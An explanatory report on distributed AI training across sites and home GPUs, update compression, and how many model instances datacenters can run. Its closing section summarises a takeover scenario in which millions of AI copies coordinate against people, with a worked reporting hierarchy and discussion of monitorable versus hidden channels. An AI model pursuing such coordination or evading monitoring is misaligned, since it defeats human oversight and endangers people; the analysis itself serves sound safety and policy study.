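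The baselines used different data and training recipes, so how much the slow links reduced the model's quality is hard to tell. Covenant AI could use newer collections of filtered web text, and it finished the run with higher-quality text that included math, code and instructions. These advantages may have hidden some harm from the compression. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. A controlled comparison would require training a second 72-billion-parameter model in one datacenter on the same data.

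Training recipes can matter more than size. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's Consilience 40B as the largest distributed pretraining run until then, by both model size and data. Yet the version that Lidin and colleagues tested averaged 49.0% on the same seven tests, while INTELLECT-1, which has a quarter as many parameters and was trained on slightly less text, averaged 57.7%.

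### One model spread over consumer GPUs

In both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant needs enough memory for a full replica. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of a server with eight B200s at about $50 an hour and says that almost no one can join on those terms. (Cruz works on a competing system.)

Pluralis Research instead divides the model among the participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how this system trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, mostly on consumer GPUs. The system splits the model's 32 layers into seven stages of four or six layers each. Each worker is a computer with one GPU and a copy of a single stage, so no worker has the whole model.

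Separate programs called trainers, which need no GPU, pass data between the stages. A trainer sends a passage to a worker in the first stage, receives the resulting hidden states, forwards them to a worker in the second stage, and so on. After the last stage, gradients travel back through the same workers in reverse order. Faster workers receive more passages, and trainers skip workers that have stopped responding.

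Pipeline parallelism normally sends far too much data for a home connection. A passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of hidden states at every boundary between stages, and a 200 Mb/s link takes 3.4 seconds to send them. A GPU in the middle of the pipeline needs only about 0.3 seconds to process the passage.

Pluralis reduces the data by a factor of 100 by restricting what each layer can add to the hidden state, which has 5,120 numbers per token in this model. All the layers' outputs lie along the same 51 or so directions, so the sender only needs to transmit about 51 numbers per token, just as two coordinates are enough to locate a point known to be on a tabletop. The rest of the hidden state depends only on the token and its position, which the receiver already knows, so the receiver can reconstruct the full state exactly. The passage then takes 0.03 seconds to send.

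The reconstruction is exact, but the restriction makes the model smaller. An unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters.

Workers with the same stage also have to keep their weights similar. After every 20 steps they average a different 5% of the weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps, or about five and a half hours. They continue training during the exchange and add the correction when it arrives. Each contributor uploads about 1.45 gigabits per exchange, an average of only 1.5 Mb/s. Newcomers spend their first 500 steps, nearly seven hours, catching up before their changes count.

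The run lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. 330 contributor machines took part, but Pluralis allowed only about 60 at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the model's loss rose briefly and then recovered without intervention.

Pluralis supplied much of the hardware itself. It ran all the workers in the first and last stages, four workers in each of the five middle stages, and all the machines that computed averages. The first and last stages accounted for 30% of the theoretical computing power. If Pluralis used the same kind of GPU in the middle stages, its 44 machines provided more than half of the total.

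Avraham and colleagues report that the system processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could theoretically perform, 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. Latency slowed the workers more than bandwidth did. Workers with the longest delays, 60 to 80 milliseconds, processed about 40% fewer passages than those with the shortest. Part of this gap is due to hardware, since the distant workers also tended to have weaker GPUs. Bandwidth above the required 200 Mb/s made no difference.

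Delay matters more here than in DiLoCo because each passage crosses the network at every stage, whereas DiLoCo uses the network once every half hour. Pluralis rejected machines with delays above 80 milliseconds. If that limit is for a round trip, the machines can be at most 8,000 kilometers of fiber apart, so the method is less suited to a worldwide network than its use of home computers might suggest.

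The loss stayed slightly above that of a centralized reference run, which ended after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison mainly measures the harm from unreliable machines and connections. In a smaller test with a model of about 1 billion parameters, Agora matched a centralized run, but that test also used sparse averaging throughout.

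### The three runs compared

The number of operations in this table is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, except for Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis measured it. The test scores are averages over the seven tests mentioned above.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
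| Operations | 6 × 10²² | 5 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² |
| Contributors at one time | Up to 14 | 17 on average | About 60, plus 44 Pluralis machines |
| Hardware of each | 8 H100s | 8 B200s | 1 GPU, usually a consumer model |
| Link speed | 0.5–4 Gb/s | 0.5 Gb/s down and 0.11 Gb/s up, as reported | At least 0.2 Gb/s down, median 0.7 Gb/s |
| Compute utilization | 83% | 94.5%, as reported | 54% |
| Quality | 57.7%, against 61.3% for LLaMA-2-7B | 69.6%, against 71.3% for LLaMA-2-70B | Loss slightly above a centralized run with the same compression |

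Pluralis-8B's 54% utilization is the share of time the GPUs were busy, while its 63% efficiency compares the whole system's output with that of a conventional cluster.

The first two runs used copies like those Hinton describes, which learn separately and pool their weight changes, at distances of thousands of kilometers. But there were fewer than 20 copies on average, and each ran on a server whose GPUs had fast links to one another. Pluralis-8B involved far more people, but together they trained one model that none of them could run alone.

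None of the runs tested thousands of replicas. Covenant-72B's downloads grow with every replica added. Pluralis decided against adding workers to its slowest stage because it expected their weights to drift apart and the model to learn more slowly.

### Larger models in shorter runs

Splitting a model among participants should become easier as models grow. If a model's hidden states become twice as wide, the stages send each other twice as much data but do four times as much computing, so the network has more time to send each byte. This assumes the compression stays the same and the GPUs don't get faster.

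Orion-100B offers some support for this. Its developers split a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 stages and trained three replicas of each stage on 48 A100 GPUs in five US datacenters. They compressed the signals between stages by a factor of 64, and the system trained at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place. They stopped because of the cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B was trained on. At 9,000 tokens a second, a full run with 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years. Cruz presents the run as a demonstration that the system works, which is fair.

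Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that Jon Durbin trained an even larger model, with 176 billion parameters, over four machines connected by the internet.

No pretraining run completed since Pluralis-8B seems to have come close to Covenant-72B in size. In spring 2026, TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quoted a developer called Const promising a trillion-parameter model on Bittensor Subnet 3, the blockchain network that had coordinated Covenant-72B. The model that came out of the project's competition in August has 10 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I*.

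Teutonic-I also avoided most communication by doing without averaging. Participants each downloaded the current best model, trained it further on their own and submitted the result. A submission that predicted text reliably better than the current best became everyone's new starting point. This happened 203 times in 70 days, or about once every eight hours. Downloading 20 gigabytes of weights that often requires an average of only 5 Mb/s.

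The drawback is that participants can't combine what they learn. More than 90% of the 2,163 challenges failed, and the others couldn't use whatever those models had learned.

### Hardware as the limit

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used by the largest conventional ones, such as Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for the largest conventional ones. At those rates, the gap would close in about five years, but Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue and doesn't expect internet training to catch up this decade.

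The forecast matters for policy because many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large datacenters, where governments can find it. If anyone could train a frontier model across thousands of scattered computers, enforcement would be much harder.

Epoch AI considers bandwidth the lesser obstacle. INTELLECT-1 reduced traffic only by exchanging updates rarely and using 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. Training that model on proportionally more text would take 64 times as much computing. Covenant-72B supports the estimate of model size, since it is seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, though it may have had faster connections and learned from only slightly more text.

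Gathering enough hardware looks harder. Epoch AI puts the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than the largest datacenters. The training run itself appears to have averaged only about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, over 4,000 times slower than those datacenters, based on 17 replicas that each process 11.8 million tokens in a 21-minute round.

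Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to gauge how large such networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein simulations, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the runs that produced the frontier models of 2023 and early 2024. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy an AI datacenter of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

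From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that training networks might grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The upper figure depends on paying participants as well as Bitcoin pays its miners. Miners earn money directly from the network, but contributors to a jointly trained model could earn comparable amounts only if somebody sold or subsidized the model. Companies that can afford frontier training can also build their own datacenters, which are more efficient.

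Growth already seems to have fallen behind the trend. If training runs had grown 20-fold each year from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, they would reach 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations by November 2026. Covenant-72B used about a fiftieth of that. However, the gap to useful frontier models may be smaller than the gap to Grok 4. Kaplan's figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is under 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 200 times what Covenant-72B used.

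Pluralis-8B attracted more volunteers than its system could manage, but this doesn't show that hardware is easy to find. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of these never got in, mostly because the run was full. The volunteers' GPUs averaged about 300 trillion operations a second in theory. Even if all 612 had joined at once and run at full speed, they would have had less than a thousandth of the computing power of one of the largest datacenters.

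## Learning from instances at many sites and sending back new weights

Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware much better than pretraining, because most of the work is instances attempting tasks on their own. Instances at many sites can try the tasks, report the results to a central trainer, and receive new weights that reflect what worked. Among current methods, this comes closest to Hinton's picture, in which every copy benefits from what each one learns.

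### One round of learning

The tasks need an automatic score. Math problems with known answers have one, and so do programs that must pass a set of tests. A round works as follows:

1. Instances at all sites attempt tasks with the current weights. Researchers call each attempt a rollout.
2. The sites send the text of the attempts and their scores to the trainer.
3. The trainer, a cluster with a fast local network, changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
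4. The trainer sends the new weights to all sites.

A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose 16 instances attempt a problem and four solve it. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 when the trainer computes its gradient. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the problem adds nothing to the gradient.

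The instances don't compute gradients or exchange anything with each other, whereas every copy in Hinton's example and in DiLoCo does its own learning.

### Small messages in, large messages out

In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes rounds of 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, all the text in a round would be about 92 megabytes. The weights take up 62 gigabytes, and every machine that attempts problems needs a copy.

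The scores contain far less information than the text. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so 4,096 scores carry at most half a kilobyte. The trainer turns this information into small adjustments to billions of weights, so an update is far larger than the amount of information the instances found out in the round.

The trainer has to send 8 trillion bits to update a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. This takes 800 seconds at 10 Gb/s, about 4.4 hours at 500 Mb/s, and 0.06 seconds at the 136 Tb/s of WhiteFiber's link. Signal travel time adds only about 0.1 seconds, even to the far side of the Earth. A company with its own fiber can therefore update a distant site almost at once, while one with rented connections has to send less data.

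The trainer should also send the weights to only one site and have the sites relay them. With a single 10 Gb/s connection, sending separate copies to 20 sites one after another would take 4.4 hours. If the trainer instead cuts the weights into 1,000 pieces, and each site passes each piece to the next site while receiving another, the last site has everything after about 815 seconds, only slightly later than the first. Machines at the same site can copy the weights from each other over the local network.

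### Sending only what changed

Most weights don't need to be sent after a step of reinforcement learning, because the step leaves them unchanged at the precision the instances use. Instances often use weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives 0.019 as the median size of a weight. Near that value, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, while a step typically changes a weight by about 0.000003.

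The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which these small movements add up. A weight in the instances' copy changes only when the trainer's value has moved far enough to round to a different BF16 number. At this pace, about one weight in 40 changes at each step. Larger weights change less often because the gaps between BF16 numbers are wider at larger values.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights stayed the same from one training step to the next, and over 98% stayed the same over eight steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model that sends out new weights every 50 seconds, sending only the changes lowers the bandwidth needed for 90% utilization from 20 Gb/s to 0.2 Gb/s. The receiver still ends up with exactly the same 16-bit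 weights.

Several other groups have built similar systems. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, trained models across up to four regions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, sent updates between two regions of Amazon's cloud. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives figures for a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, of about a terabyte:

| Source | Model | Full weights | Changes only | Reduction |
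|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB | 34–60× |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 140 MB | 100× |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 15.6 GB | 202 MB | 77× |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 247 GB | 5.8 GB | 42× |
| Fireworks AI | Not given | 1,100 GB | 22 GB | 50× |

The reductions vary partly because the sender must also specify which weights changed, and methods differ in how they do this. Hugging Face uses four bytes for each position and two for the new value, so changes to 1% of the weights take 3% of the original size. Ruan and colleagues record only the distance from the previous changed weight, which usually fits in one or two bytes. The figure from Jiang and colleagues comes from a deliberately hard test in which 3% of the weights changed. In actual training, they measured changes to 0.6 to 1.2% of the weights in the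 first five steps of six models, and about 2% somewhat later in two of them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Sending the full weights between the two regions took 87.5 minutes, while sending only the changes took 2.5 to 5 minutes. Finding the changes also takes time, so with 32 GPUs for training, sending all the weights would be faster on links above about 200 Gb/s. Sending only the changes therefore helps most on rented connections and is unnecessary on links like Meta's or WhiteFiber's.

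Such an update is useful only to a receiver that has exactly the previous version. Systems therefore send a full copy occasionally so that new or interrupted machines can catch up. Fireworks AI reports 94% less traffic over 50 steps, rather than the 98% the table implies, which would fit two full copies and 48 small updates.

Ruan and colleagues tested this with a trainer in the United States. When they spread four GPUs over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland instead of keeping them all in Canada, throughput fell by 14%, compared with 83% when they sent full weights. They also sent each update only once to each region, where one machine passed it on to the others. This raised throughput by 4 to 14% between Canada and Australia.

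Another way to shrink the message is to train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. The best-known version is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model like Llama 3 70B contains tables of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, 67 million numbers each. For such a table, LoRA trains two thin tables, for example 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. Together the thin tables contain 262,000 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original. At that ratio, an add-on for the whole model would be about half a gigabyte, and the sites would need the original 140 gigabytes only once.

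But every change to a table has to be a combination of just 16 patterns, which may limit what the model can learn. The add-on also saves less bandwidth than you'd expect from its small size, because compressed updates to the full weights are often only 1 or 2% of their original size.

### Working with slightly old weights

If the instances stopped work until new weights arrived, slow links would leave their GPUs idle. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the instances keep working with the old weights, and the trainer updates the model using attempts by an earlier version. According to Epoch AI, that version is commonly two to five training steps behind.

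Suppose a training step takes 22 minutes. Over a 500 Mb/s link, the full weights of the trillion-parameter model would be 12 steps old on arrival and 24 steps old by the time the next set replaced them. Sending only the changes would take five minutes, or a quarter of a step, if they come to 2% of the full size.

Old attempts can skew training because they show what an earlier version of the model tended to do. If the earlier version chose a word 1% of the time and the current one chooses it 10% of the time, that word is underrepresented in the old attempts. Trainers can correct for this by weighting the word by the ratio of the two probabilities, here ten, but large ratios make the updates erratic, so trainers cap them. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that methods with a fixed cap become increasingly fragile as the lag grows, which can make training unstable in its later stages.

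Experiments have given different results on how much lag is harmless. Before training INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues tested lags of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its rewards rose just as they did without any lag. Ruan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps and then gave it 16 tries at each problem from AIME 2024, a math competition. It solved 72.8% of the problems after training with a one-step lag, 67.4% with two steps and 63.0% with four.

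The contest has only 30 problems, so the drop from 72.8% to 63.0% is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the scores were 90.4%, 88.8% and 89.0%. These results are some evidence of harm at two steps, but not of steadily increasing harm.

In *DORA* (2026), older weights appeared to lower the success rate only because harder problems take longer, so attempts at them are more likely to finish after an update. With lags of up to three steps, attempts with current weights succeeded 58.9% of the time and attempts with weights one step old succeeded 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. The model improved by only 0.113% per step, so attempts three steps old should be at most about 0.34% worse. This estimate covers only the quality of the old attempts, and training on them could still cause other problems.

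Longer lags clearly harm training unless the trainer compensates. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO got worse with a 16-step lag and collapsed with a 32-step lag. GAC, which adjusts the gradients, scored 53.7% on reasoning tests with a 16-step lag, compared with 53.8% for ordinary training with no lag. Even when training stays stable, a lag can slow it down. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly in the first 400 steps when the researchers allowed it to train on older attempts.

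These numbers are hard to compare because a "step" can mean different things. INTELLECT-2's trainer updated the weights eight times per round, so a lag of two rounds covered 16 updates. But its learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was a tenth of the one Miahi and Belilovsky used. The distance the weights have moved probably matters more than the number of updates.

### INTELLECT-2

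INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and learned from math and programming problems. The trainer ran on a central cluster that Prime Intellect controlled, while anyone could contribute machines to attempt the problems. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines. The attempts used about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, so less than a fifth of the total computing had to be in one place.

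Jaghouar and colleagues distributed the weights through relay servers. They split each new version into pieces, and contributors could start downloading before the relays had all of them. Each contributor's software measured the relays' speed and reliability and used the better ones more often. It didn't always pick the fastest relay, because contributors would then have crowded onto the same one. Sending the 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mb/s.

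In the main run, sending the weights took 14 minutes, and the instances then needed about 29 minutes to produce enough attempts for the next round. The total of 43 minutes was about the length of two 21-minute training steps, so with a lag of two steps, the trainer spent very little time waiting.

A lesson from one attempt took roughly an hour to reach every instance, including the time to collect the attempts, train on them and send out the result. Putting all the machines at one site would have saved most of the 14 minutes but none of the remaining time.

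Contributors could have cheated, for example by running a smaller model, so their software had to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's hidden states with each attempt. Prime Intellect's checkers could recompute the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the text, because they could process all the text's tokens in parallel.

The gains over the starting model were small:

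| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. That is plausible, but they did no comparison run at a single site, so the scores are little evidence about the effect of distance. The run is better evidence that the logistics work. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

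### Commercial training in 2026

The clearest commercial example is Composer 2, a programming model from the company Cursor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The training job used GPUs in three regions, and the instances that attempted tasks ran in clusters in the United States and Europe. These instances worked on code hosted on virtual computers in four regions.

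After every step, the trainer uploaded the changed weights to shared cloud storage. Each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the full model without a direct connection to the trainer. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", less than the 22 gigabytes in Fireworks AI's example, even though Fireworks AI ran the instances for Composer 2. One possible reason for the difference is a lower-precision number format, in which even fewer weights change. Fireworks AI, which sells this service, says new weights reach clusters around the world within a few minutes.

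Some programming tasks take so long that the weights change before an attempt finishes. Cursor's system could switch an instance to the new weights mid-task, so at least the later part of the attempt came from a more recent version. Training also continued through many partial or complete outages of the services that ran the instances and their tasks.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own test, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Part of this gain came from additional pretraining on code, and Cursor doesn't report how the model would have done with everything at one site. But the company did train a competitive commercial model across multiple sites, and it followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Microsoft also lists reinforcement learning among the work it wants to distribute over its AI WAN, but doesn't describe a particular training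 run.

### After a model is released

Sharing through weights mostly stops when training ends. Companies generally keep a released model's weights fixed until the next version. If an instance works out how to fix an unusual bug for one user, neither its own weights nor those of other instances change. It can still share the solution as text for other instances to read.

A company could run the same loop on its users' conversations and release new weights every few hours. But most conversations have no automatic score, and they may contain private information or deliberate attempts to mislead the model. The company would also want to test each new version before release. A single success changes the weights only slightly, so the other instances might still be unable to fix the bug.

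Learning continuously from experience was still a research goal in late 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces a podcast episode with two researchers who founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network learned earlier. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable".

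If instances updated their own weights as they worked, they would no longer be identical. A company would have to merge their weights regularly, as DiLoCo does with its replicas, or store a separate set of changes for each one.

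## Which AI populations are in one place and which are spread out

The largest datacenters can each run somewhere between half a million and 70 million instances at once, so as many instances as a country has people could share one site's fast network. But most of the world's AI hardware is at other sites, and many instances at the same site never communicate with each other.

### How many instances one site can run

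The estimate is a simple product:

*instances at a site = accelerators × simultaneous instances per accelerator*

Colossus 2 is a datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power (the power available to computing hardware), about 110,000 GB200 chips, and at least 330,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell chip with 50% more memory. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had more power, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity.

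One chip can serve many instances because they share a single set of weights. To produce a token, the chips read the weights from memory, and one reading serves every waiting instance. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the time this takes for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200s. Reading the weights takes 0.9 ms. Each instance with an 8,000-token prompt adds only 0.0005 ms for its own KV cache, so it takes about 1,700 instances to double the time.

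Epoch AI then estimates the total output of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, if every user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing that output by the number of chips and by 35 tokens a second gives 168 instances per chip with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 50 with 25,000 and 4 with 128,000. The last figure is low partly because Epoch AI assumes that an instance rereads all 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, whereas an agent usually keeps its cache between steps and reads only what is new.

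In Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), simulated agents work through recorded programming tasks, with pauses for tool use, while testers add agents until the responses become too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with at least 30 tokens a second in three quarters of requests.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed real programming sessions with much longer texts. In its tests of the same model, a server with eight B300s ran 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip, and a server with eight B200s ran 196. The B300 server had room for 43 million tokens of KV cache in its fastest memory, and the B200 server had room for 22 million. Both servers therefore had room for about 112,000 tokens per session, which suggests that memory limits the number of sessions.

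The most capable models need more hardware per agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents running the best models would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so this is about 33 to 167 million agents. If the DeepSeek estimate assumes the benchmark's 57.5 agents per chip, the estimate for the best models is one to five agents per chip.

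The table applies these figures to Colossus 2:

| Model and setting | Instances per chip | Instances at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token prompts | 168 | 74 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis benchmark | 57.5 | 25 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000-token prompts | 50 | 22 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX sessions | 25 (GB200) to 48 (GB300) | 19 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token prompts | 4 | 1.8 million |
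| Best models, from Li and Bye | 1 to 5 | 0.4 to 2.2 million |

The last row is the least certain. Quilici and colleagues think Claude Fable 5 has about as many parameters as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, so size alone wouldn't make the best models 11 to 57 times as demanding. Speed also matters, since a chip that gives each instance more tokens a second can serve fewer instances.

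Estimating the number of agents from a site's power instead gives too high a count. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would mean 58 million agents at Colossus 2. The per-megawatt figure comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, which counts only the power that the chips and their memory draw during the test, a little under a kilowatt per chip. Colossus 2 has more than 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, because processors, switches and other equipment need power too.

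All these figures assume that the whole site only runs instances of one model, but Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI share it, and some of its chips are probably training new models at any given time. A project like OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem would still fit easily. At one to five agents per chip, its 10,000 agents would need 2,000 to 10,000 chips, or at most 2.3% of the site.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the largest site gained as much efficiency as the average one, the number of agents it can run has been growing almost sixfold a year.

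### The share of the world's hardware at one site

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. The largest site had the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million, or about 4% of the total if the world's stock had kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

The world's AI population is spread out, though much less evenly than people are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Some sites may also be less unified than they appear, because Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one datacenter, whether or not a network joins them.

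Hardware limits explain only part of this spread. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second in early 2026, including the text their models read. If instances read 8 to 25 tokens for each one they wrote, and wrote 35 a second, about 5 to 16 million instances were writing at any moment. Colossus 2 could run that many copies of Kimi K2.6. Instances are spread out largely because the chips belong to many companies, which want them near users or cheap power and run models that need more hardware than Kimi.

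### Three populations and their links

A laboratory's internal instances, which write its code and run its experiments, have the best links. Instances on one campus can easily exchange all five kinds of message, but large laboratories use several campuses. Anthropic, for example, uses New Carlisle, part of Colossus 2 and, since May 2026, all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Both Colossus sites are in Memphis, roughly 800 kilometers from New Carlisle, so a signal takes at least 4 ms to travel between the cities. A company that rents from several owners may also lack the kind of dedicated fiber that Meta has between its own sites.

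A public chatbot or programming service runs in many regions, and its instances probably outnumber a laboratory's internal ones. The public instances also interact with each other the least. Thousands of conversations may share one rack and one set of weights, but the software keeps each user's text separate for privacy. So two instances can be in the same chip's memory and have no way to communicate.

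Such a service must keep each conversation close to its KV cache. Quilici and colleagues describe a test on GB200s in which each of four chips held its own part of the cache. When the system sent conversations to the wrong chip, it had to process their text again. It reused only 28.8% of the stored text, although 96% was reusable. Since moving a conversation between chips can be this wasteful, a service has good reason not to move one to another continent in the middle of a task.

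The third population consists of copies on rented servers and home computers. A home connection that uploads 60 Mb/s can carry the text output of 33,000 instances but is very slow for anything larger. The table assumes a model with about 70 billion parameters, and the times are for one upload at that speed:

| Message | Laboratory's own campuses | Public service in many regions | Scattered machines |
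|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap |
| KV cache for 32,768 tokens | Cheap on one campus; between campuses, depends on the model | Slow over rented links | Impractical (24 minutes) |
| Gradient at every step | Cheap on one campus; practical between campuses with petabit fiber | Impractical | Impractical (5 hours) |
| Merged weight changes | Cheap | Practical, but released models rarely have any to merge | Slow (4 minutes if compressed to 2 gigabytes) |
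| Whole weights | Cheap | Slow, but needed only once per version | Slow (5 hours) |

Scattered machines also run far fewer instances per chip. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, an H200 could serve 1.4 agents, and a GB300 could serve 41 times as many. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up about 0.8 of the 1.1 terabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s, leaving little for KV caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes and can spread one set of weights over all its chips. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, fast local links evidently increase the number of instances as well as what they can send each other.

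Volunteers would therefore struggle to run as many AI instances as a large datacenter can. At its peak, Folding@home performed about a thousandth as many operations per second as Colossus 2 can, though the two figures are for operations of different precision. Rented servers could run far more instances than volunteers' computers, but someone has to pay for them.

### Could many copies act together against people?

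Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so the hardware that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, the same amount of computing would run about 300 million copies for a year.

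Karnofsky then supposes that all these copies want to take power from people. They could earn money, break into computer systems, recruit human allies and acquire hardware that people can't easily reach. He argues that a hostile population with human skills and numbers comparable to ours would threaten civilization, even if no member were a genius.

With today's best models, 300 million instances would need well over a hundred sites like Colossus 2, so a population of this size would be spread out. The instances could work separately without any network, but acting as a group takes some communication, and text would probably be enough. If each instance wrote 100 tokens a second, all their text would come to 540 Gb/s, which would fit in one 800 Gb/s channel on a fiber.

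No instance could read all that, so the copies would need some kind of hierarchy. Suppose every instance writes a 500-token report, and a coordinator summarizes each set of 100 reports in another 500 tokens. Four levels of coordinators cover 100 million instances, and a fifth covers the rest. Reading 50,000 tokens takes about 3 seconds and writing 500 takes 5, so the final summary is ready after about 45 seconds. Sending a decision back down adds little time, since the coordinators only have to forward it. Even if each of the ten trips, five up and five down, went halfway around the world, the signals would spend only one second in the fiber.

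Bandwidth and distance are therefore weak safeguards against this scenario, and limiting instances' access to one another is a stronger one. Instances of a public service would first have to create a channel, perhaps through a website or files on customers' computers, and people could monitor it. KV caches or hidden states would be much harder for people to read than plain text, and they are easiest to exchange within a single campus. But a population on one campus depends on one power supply, and people know where the campus is. Epoch AI tracks such sites by satellite, partly by counting their cooling units.

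### Coordination without messages

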